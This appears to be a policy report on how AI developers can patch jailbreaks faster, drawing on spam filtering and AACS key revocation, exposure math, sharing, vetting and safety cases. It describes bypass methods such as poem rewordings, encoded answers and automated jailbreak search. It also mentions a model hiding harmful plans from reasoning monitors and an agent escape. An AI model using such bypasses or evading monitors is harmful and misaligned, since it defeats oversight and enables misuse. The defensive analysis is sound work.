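score = log(*P*(spam) / *P*(genuine)) + Σ log(*P*(*xᵢ* | spam) / *P*(*xᵢ* | genuine))

The filter blocks an email if its score is above a threshold. The spammer can change any feature of the email, but each change has a cost. For example, misspelling a product name may put off some buyers. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the score down to the threshold, and makes them only if the email would still be profitable.

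In an invented example, the filter blocks scores above 5 and a spam email scores 7. Adding an innocent word such as "meeting" lowers the score by 1 and costs the spammer 1 unit. Misspelling the product's name lowers it by 2 and costs 5 units. The spammer will therefore add two innocent words, at a cost of 2 units, instead of misspelling the name.

The filter can do the same calculation. When it receives an email that looks innocent, it works out which spam emails a spammer would have disguised to look exactly like it. It then compares the chance that the email is one of those with the chance that it is genuine. In the researchers' experiments, a filter that did this greatly outperformed an ordinary one against disguised spam.

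Anthropic's safety margin applies the same idea more crudely. It blocks everything in its band, while the filter in the game blocks only the emails that a spammer would find worth producing. An AI developer could in principle be equally selective and block fewer harmless requests.

But the researchers assumed that each side knows the other's costs, and that the spammer is trying to beat an ordinary filter, unaware that the new one was designed to anticipate his changes. A spammer who learned about the new filter could choose a different disguise. For jailbreaks, the losses are also much harder to estimate. A misspelled product name costs a spammer some sales, but an attacker who rewords a prompt as a poem may lose nothing, and nobody can list all the possible rewordings.

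### How spam became tolerable

The security company Kaspersky estimated that almost half of all email in 2024 was spam. Most people see little of it, partly because email providers stopped relying only on the wording of messages to identify it.

Providers also judge the sender. They keep records of which internet addresses and domains have sent spam, and technical standards let them check whether a message came from the domain it names. Since 2024 Google has required anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail users to pass these checks and to keep spam complaints below 0.3%. Rewording a message does not help a sender with a bad reputation. Spammers can get around this by using hacked computers and accounts, but they have to keep finding new ones as providers block the old ones.

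This works because spam earns so little per message. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) took control of part of a network of hacked computers and measured how many people bought from a spam campaign. Nearly 350 million emails led to 28 sales, or one sale for every 12.5 million emails. If a better filter blocked nine-tenths of the messages that had been getting through, the spammer would have to send 125 million emails for each sale, and could go out of business even though some spam still got through.

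Defenders can also raise a spammer's costs outside the email system. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) found that a handful of banks processed payments for 95% of the spam-advertised medicines, counterfeit goods and software in their study. Replacing a bank is much harder than replacing a web address. A more direct proposal was to make every sender's computer solve a small puzzle before each email, but this never became common. It would have burdened senders of honest newsletters, while spammers could have made hacked computers solve the puzzles.

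Email providers constantly retrain their filters on reports from users. A user can mark spam in the inbox with one click, or move a genuine message out of the spam folder. Each report gives the provider a labelled example of a missed attack or a false positive.

AI developers get much less of this help from users, because the person who sees a successful jailbreak is usually the attacker, and any victims may never learn that a model was involved. Blocked users complain, so a developer that relied on user reports would hear far more about false positives than about bypasses. If it retrained on those reports alone, its safeguards would gradually become too permissive.

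### Copy protection with replaceable keys

Programmers broke the encryption on DVDs in 1999, and the film industry couldn't change it without making millions of existing players useless. The successor, the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), protected HD DVD and Blu-ray discs from 2006. Its designers expected pirates to extract secret keys from some players, so they built in a way to replace the keys.

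Under AACS, each player has its own set of secret keys, and each disc carries a block of data called a media key block. The player uses its keys and this block to calculate another key, which it needs to unlock the film. If a player's keys leak, revocation works as follows:

1. The organisation that licenses AACS creates a new media key block, which works with every player's keys except the leaked ones.
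2. Film studios put the new block on all new discs.
3. Owners of the affected player install an update with fresh keys. Until they do, they cannot play new discs.

Pirates tested this system within months. In December 2006 a programmer released software that could copy an HD DVD once someone had extracted the film's key. On 11 February 2007, an online forum member published a more powerful key that worked on the discs released up to then. The licensing organisation announced on 16 April that it was revoking keys, and the first discs with the new block were due in shops on 22 May. Pirates reportedly had the replacement key several days earlier, from an advance copy of a film, and someone posted it online on 23 May.

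The patch, which revoked and replaced the leaked key, took 100 days to reach shops, and the workaround was ready before then. Keys for several later versions also leaked. Revocation had not fixed the weakness that exposed the first key. A film player on a home computer has to use its keys on a machine the pirate controls, so a pirate who has learned how to extract one key has a good chance of extracting the next.

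AACS had two further limits. A new media key block could not protect discs that people had already bought, so the leaked key kept working on those. The licensing organisation could also revoke a player's leaked keys only if it knew which player they came from. Ed Felten and J. Alex Halderman, computer scientists at Princeton University, pointed out in early 2007 that pirates could keep a player's keys secret and publish only the keys to individual films. People could then copy the films without the organisation learning which player's keys to revoke.

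AI models with published weights have the same problem as AACS, which is that the attacker controls the computer running the safeguard. Their position is worse, because people who want to watch new films have a reason to update their players, while an attacker has no reason to replace a downloaded model with a safer version.

### What carries over to AI safeguards

Developers who run a model on their own servers have a large advantage over software companies and film studios, because attackers can't look for customers who haven't installed the latest patch. Attackers also can't compare the old and new classifiers line by line, so they have to send prompts and see what the system blocks, which takes longer.

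This removes most of Rescorla's objection to reporting flaws. In his model, disclosure causes harm because attackers learn about a flaw while many computers are still unpatched. He noted that the trade-off changes if a company can fix a flaw without revealing it. The developer of a hosted model can do that, so acting on a report does the public little harm, even if it eliminates only a tiny share of the possible jailbreaks. The objection still applies if the technique also works on other companies' models or on downloadable ones.

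The lesson about root causes is harder to apply to AI safeguards. Project Zero's researchers can usually trace an attack to particular lines of code and check whether a patch corrects them, but a boundary that a model learned in training has no such lines to inspect. The closest equivalent to browser hardening is to change what a safeguard can detect, as Anthropic did with its exchange classifier.

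AI developers may also find it harder to build up gains over many years, because patching one model doesn't guarantee that the next will have fewer weaknesses. OpenBSD improved while most of its code stayed the same, but AI companies replace their models every few months. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 less than three months after Fable 5. A developer can keep its classifiers and its collection of old attacks, but each new model may respond differently to them and may decipher disguised requests that its predecessor could not.

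The success of spam filtering is relevant mainly to misuse that depends on volume. Someone who uses a model to write fraudulent emails runs a business much like a spammer's, and a safeguard that blocks most attempts and keeps closing accounts can make that business unprofitable. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon isn't trying to make a profit and may need to complete only one project, even if it takes many answers from the model. Missing one email in a thousand is good performance for a spam filter, but a safeguard that misses one serious weapons project in a thousand could allow more harm than all the spam ever sent.

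## How revision can be made to keep pace with attackers

Developers will probably always have jailbreaks to patch, but they can try to reduce the number of serious bypasses open at any time and limit what attackers gain from those that remain.

### A model of exposure

Suppose attackers find serious bypasses of a model at an average rate λ, and each stays usable for an average time *W*, from its first use until a patch stops it. Little's law, a result from the study of queues, gives the average number open at once:

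*L* = λ*W*

If the bypasses also arrive at random and independently, the chance that at least one is open at a given moment is

1 − *e*^(−*L*)

With two new bypasses a month, each open for 15 days, *L* is 1 and the chance is 63%. If the developer cuts the window to 3 days, *L* falls to 0.2 and the chance to 18%. Halving the number of new bypasses reduces *L* as much as halving the window does, so a developer can start with whichever is easier.

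The model treats λ and *W* as steady. In practice, bypasses probably come in bursts, for instance after a release or when someone publishes a technique with many variants. Realistic values are also hard to find. 0DIN receives hundreds of vulnerability reports a month through its bounty programme, but does not say how many are serious. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that neither officials nor the public can see how quickly developers fix jailbreaks.

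The most important assumption is that every bypass eventually closes, which may not hold for bypasses the developer has not detected and so cannot deliberately patch. Suppose the developer in the example misses one bypass in ten. After a year, an average of 2.4 undetected bypasses will be open, in addition to the ones it is working on. The chance that at least one bypass is open is 96% with a 15-day window and 92% with a 3-day window, so patching five times faster barely reduces it. Undetected bypasses probably build up more slowly than this, since a new model or a patch for a similar attack may close some by accident.

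If *h* is the average harm that one open bypass causes per month, the expected harm per month is λ × *W* × *h*. Most proposals mainly reduce one of these quantities:

| Quantity | Proposals that reduce it |
|---|---|
| λ, the rate of new serious bypasses | Fixing whole classes of attack, testing variants, automated red-teaming before release, a minimum standard |
| *W*, the time each stays open | Round-the-clock intake, response deadlines, fixes prepared in advance, sharing between developers, legal protection for researchers |
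| *h*, the harm while one is open | Layered defences, staged release, vetted access, account checks and bans |

### When fast patching is enough

Peng and colleagues, whose method builds a patch from a few observed attacks, say that a developer can rely on fast patching only if it detects attacks first. They expect monitoring to work best if most people who discover jailbreaks mean well and use methods similar to those of malicious users. The developer can then learn about a technique from a hobbyist before a criminal uses it. It also helps if people try a jailbreak on something minor, such as making the model repeat a swear word, before using it for anything dangerous.

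The other main condition is that misuse takes many queries or a long time. Suppose a weapons project needs 60 days of help and the developer closes each bypass within 3 days. The attacker would need about 20 bypasses in succession, and might give up or get caught before finding them all. Anthropic assumes that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, which fits this condition.

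Fast patching helps much less when a single exchange can cause harm. If a jailbroken model writes working attack code for a flaw in widely used software, patching the safeguard the next morning will stop the next request, but the attacker keeps the code. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response alone may be inadequate in such cases. Cybersecurity therefore seems a worse fit for rapid response than biology, although software owners can sometimes fix the flaw itself.

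More capable agents could weaken the case for fast patching even in biology, because an agent can do in one session what a person would have spread over many conversations. A 3-day window might be short enough to interrupt someone questioning a chatbot, but an agent might finish long before it closes.

Developers might also treat fast patching as an excuse to release weak safeguards. One answer is to combine patching with other defences. ARI's *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, an explainer from a policy group, lists rapid response teams as one of six layers. The other five are screening requests, screening answers, later review, bounties and threat intelligence.

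### Reducing the number of new bypasses

If a developer patches only the reported prompt, variants of that prompt can become new bypasses. Timm and colleagues recommend turning each jailbreak that testers find into a reusable template and including it in all later tests. They also recommend testing combinations of techniques.

Developers can automate much of this work before release. FAR.AI's random search of Grok 4.5 found 63 jailbreaks at an average cost of $58 each, or less than $4,000 in total. A large company could afford to repeat that search for every new version. The same software can generate millions of attacks for training classifiers.

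Developers can use a cheap automated search to find and remove the easy bypasses first, leaving skilled testers more time for the difficult ones. The main objection to automated searches is that they miss attacks that people find, as they did in the tests by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues.

FAR.AI built its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0, around this kind of testing. Under the standard, an attacker should not be able to use any known or easily discovered example of the jailbreaks on its list to get reliable, practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The list contains common public techniques and rules for combining them. Developers can meet the standard with defences that their competitors have publicly described and already use.

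FAR.AI presents the standard as a minimum, since a model that passes may still be vulnerable to other attacks. A model that fails has weaknesses that better engineering could have prevented. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. FAR.AI names no developer that has formally committed to the standard. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI services, or use it to decide which models to test more closely.

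A developer could train its safeguards on the listed techniques and pass without making them much better at stopping new ones. Like FAR.AI's tests, the standard also leaves out attacks that adjust to a model's responses. FAR.AI replies that it will add techniques in later versions and that a developer would struggle to memorise more than 100 million possible combinations. That is a reasonable defence of the standard as a minimum, but a government would be wrong to treat a pass as proof of safety. FAR.AI also tests models for developers before release, so a government using the standard would probably want other testers as well.

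A fixed minimum standard for safeguards may also become too low as models become able to give more dangerous help. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to decide how much stronger safeguards should become as capabilities increase. It makes seven recommendations towards a common standard for biology.

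### Closing bypasses sooner

Retraining a classifier can take less than an hour, so much of the exposure window comes from other delays. When Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI, he received only an automated reply, a problem that faster training would not have solved. Anthropic plans to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock, which would reduce the delay after a report arrives but not the time before someone makes one.

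**Response deadlines.** Developers are more willing to promise speed than to commit to deadlines. Anthropic promises immediate measures against the most severe jailbreaks, but its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. A developer should act well before that point. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies' safety practices, noted that Anthropic's standard for dangerous models required "rapid remediation" without a measurable procedure. Expert reviewers for the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that companies across the industry lacked clearly defined triggers for protective measures.

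OpenAI has the clearest deadline in use. Its staff have 30 minutes to rule out a serious alert about an AI agent before they pause the work. The company detected the September escape quickly, which is encouraging, but pausing a training run is much easier than patching a product that millions of people are using.

Deadlines for fixing jailbreaks could encourage narrow or badly tested patches, and some attacks need a new kind of defence that takes months to build. A developer could therefore set separate deadlines for containing a jailbreak and for fixing it. For example, it could promise to restrict the affected capability within 24 hours of confirming a serious jailbreak, then release a tested patch within ten days or publicly explain the delay.

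Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want to put outside pressure on developers. They propose a time limit on secrecy, as in coordinated disclosure, where the limit has traditionally been a few months. They also want an independent organisation to publish how often people jailbreak each model, how severe the jailbreaks are and how long fixes take. Outsiders could use these figures to roughly estimate λ and *W*. But if fix times are measured from when someone reports a bypass, they will leave out any time that attackers had already been using it.

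A developer can meet a short deadline more easily if it has already built and tested an emergency measure. Peng and colleagues call for clear procedures and efficient systems for building, testing and releasing patches, so that parts of the response can be automated. Anthropic has planned to reinforce a model's safety rules through its prompts until a patch is ready. It can also widen Fable 5's safety margin, according to its account of the model's cyber safeguards.

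A wider margin would block many harmless requests. This is easier to justify for two days than for two months, particularly if the developer widens the margin only for the affected subject. The developer would also need to set an end date, because otherwise it could leave the emergency setting in place and avoid the harder work of building an accurate patch.

**Sharing between developers.** Some developers have already agreed to warn one another about jailbreaks. In March 2025, the member firms of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about jailbreaks and other vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and that this helped them strengthen their safeguards.

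The evidence is thin because the update contains no figures for how many jailbreaks the firms shared or how quickly other firms fixed them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement. They compare this to sharing data on self-driving car crashes.

Companies have reasons not to share information, including trade secrets, competition law and the risk that a shared jailbreak will leak. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. Attackers can also choose models from companies outside the Forum, which is a larger problem. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other leading AI developers.

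Voluntary sharing can also cover bypasses that no law requires a company to report. In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) treats information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as separate tools and argues that near misses and less serious events generally belong in voluntary channels. That is sensible if companies use the channels, but a developer with an embarrassing universal jailbreak has a reason to classify it as minor and share little.

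Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. It could also host shared datasets for training classifiers. Anthropic has promised to take part in the US government's clearinghouse and to let officials test the safeguards it builds in response to significant jailbreaks.

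People are less likely to report a bypass if they might get into trouble for finding it, and testing a model for harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies. Companies often promise not to take legal action against people who report software flaws in good faith, a protection known as safe harbour. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that it may not cover jailbreaks, because many companies exclude them from their security programmes.

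They want confidentiality agreements to let researchers notify governments and other affected developers. Anthropic's cyber programme already allows reports to other developers. Ideally, researchers could also appeal a severity rating to an independent expert. If the company overruled the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision, and the case would appear in published statistics.

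The evidence that legal risk keeps people silent is mostly the writers' own experience and comments from other researchers. A malicious user who gets caught could also claim to have been doing research. Developers could limit this by protecting only people who report promptly and don't use or spread what they obtain, and the proposed clearinghouse would check submitters' identities. Even so, better protection could reduce exposure more than a faster patching system if it persuades a few more researchers to report bypasses that would otherwise stay hidden.

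### Limiting harm while a bypass is open

ARI gives an example of layered defences in which five safeguards each stop 90% of attacks. If the safeguards fail independently, only 0.001% of attacks get through all five. But if 1% of attacks use a disguise that defeats every layer, at least 1% get through, which is 1,000 times the rate for independent failures.

Developers can catch more disguises by monitoring a model's hidden reasoning as well as its final answer, as Timm and colleagues recommend. A user can tell the model to write its answer in code, but the developer doesn't have to train the model to follow such instructions in its hidden reasoning. The monitor could still fail if the model learned to leave harmful plans out of that reasoning.

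Anthropic and OpenAI both use several layers of safeguards, and their models did best in FAR.AI's tests, but the comparison doesn't show how much each layer contributed. Extra layers cost money and can block more harmless requests, although a cheap first detector like Anthropic's reduces the expense.

A developer can release a dangerous capability to a small, vetted group before offering it more widely. Fewer people can then misuse a bypass, and the developer can withdraw one organisation's access without affecting everyone else. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview and then Mythos 5. But Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, so the fact that trusted partners use it without trouble is not good evidence that Fable 5's classifiers will withstand attempts by the public to bypass them.

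Vetting helps when a request's danger depends on who is asking, because a developer can check a customer's employer and contracts. Anthropic expects to block high-risk dual-use work on Fable 5, including penetration testing and writing exploits, until it has better ways to limit access to "known good actors".

These checks depend on the security of the approved organisations. The unconfirmed suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos illustrates the danger. An employee of an approved company could also misuse the model. Developers can monitor approved accounts and revoke access, so they should keep logs even for vetted users.

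Vetting also favours large, established organisations. A small software company may have urgent security work but no contact at Anthropic, and some people object to handing over identity documents. Developers could make the process faster and offer intermediate levels of access, such as letting a customer test only systems it has proved it owns. Until they do, some defenders will use models with weaker safeguards.

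Account checks and bans can limit repeated attempts to get past safeguards, which matters because persistence works. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, based on Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of AI models.

Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the developer bans an account after five attempts. Each account then has about a 5% chance of producing a success, so an attacker needs about 20 accounts on average. Opening that many is a minor nuisance if each takes only an email address, but a serious obstacle if each requires a separate verified identity.

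Bans are much less effective against someone who starts with a finished jailbreak, because that person may succeed on the first attempt. They can also lock out security professionals whose ordinary work resembles an attack. A developer can reduce that harm by restricting the risky capability first and closing the account only after a human reviews the account.

### Safety cases that lapse

A developer can do all of this and still keep a model available after learning that its safeguards no longer work as claimed. Safety cases could prevent this if they specify in advance which evidence would invalidate them.

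For example, a safety case for a biology model might rest on three claims: testers know of no unpatched universal jailbreak, the developer fixes serious bypasses within ten days, and reviewers catch sustained misuse in the logs. If a tester finds a universal jailbreak and the developer doesn't fix it within ten days, approval for advanced biology work lapses. The developer must restrict that work until it has repaired and retested the safeguard, but other uses of the model can continue.

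Existing policies contain parts of this idea. An early version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three companies' policies and found that they set conditions for halting development or deployment if safeguards were insufficient. Google's policy has a weaker trigger, under which the company "aims" to share information with governments if a model reaches a dangerous capability level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety (Future of Life Institute, 2025). OpenAI went further in November 2026 by requiring an approved safety case for every task in its own research that uses an agent, but the requirement doesn't cover customers' use of released models.

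There is little evidence yet on how well safety cases work for AI, but the dispute over Fable 5 illustrates the problems with having no agreed conditions for withdrawing a model or bringing it back.

If a safety case claimed that no bypass existed, approvals would constantly lapse, because testers find jailbreaks in nearly every model. A more realistic claim would allow minor bypasses and limit how severe they can be and how long they can stay open. Setting these limits would still involve judgement, but both sides could argue about them before an emergency.

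Strict conditions also give a developer a reason not to look for bypasses, since a failure it never discovers cannot cancel its approval. Outside auditors could weaken this incentive if they can run their own tests and read internal records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from audits that cover a limited period to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. An annual audit would not suit a safety case that depends on a ten-day patching limit, because the approval could lapse and the model could stay in use for months before an auditor noticed.
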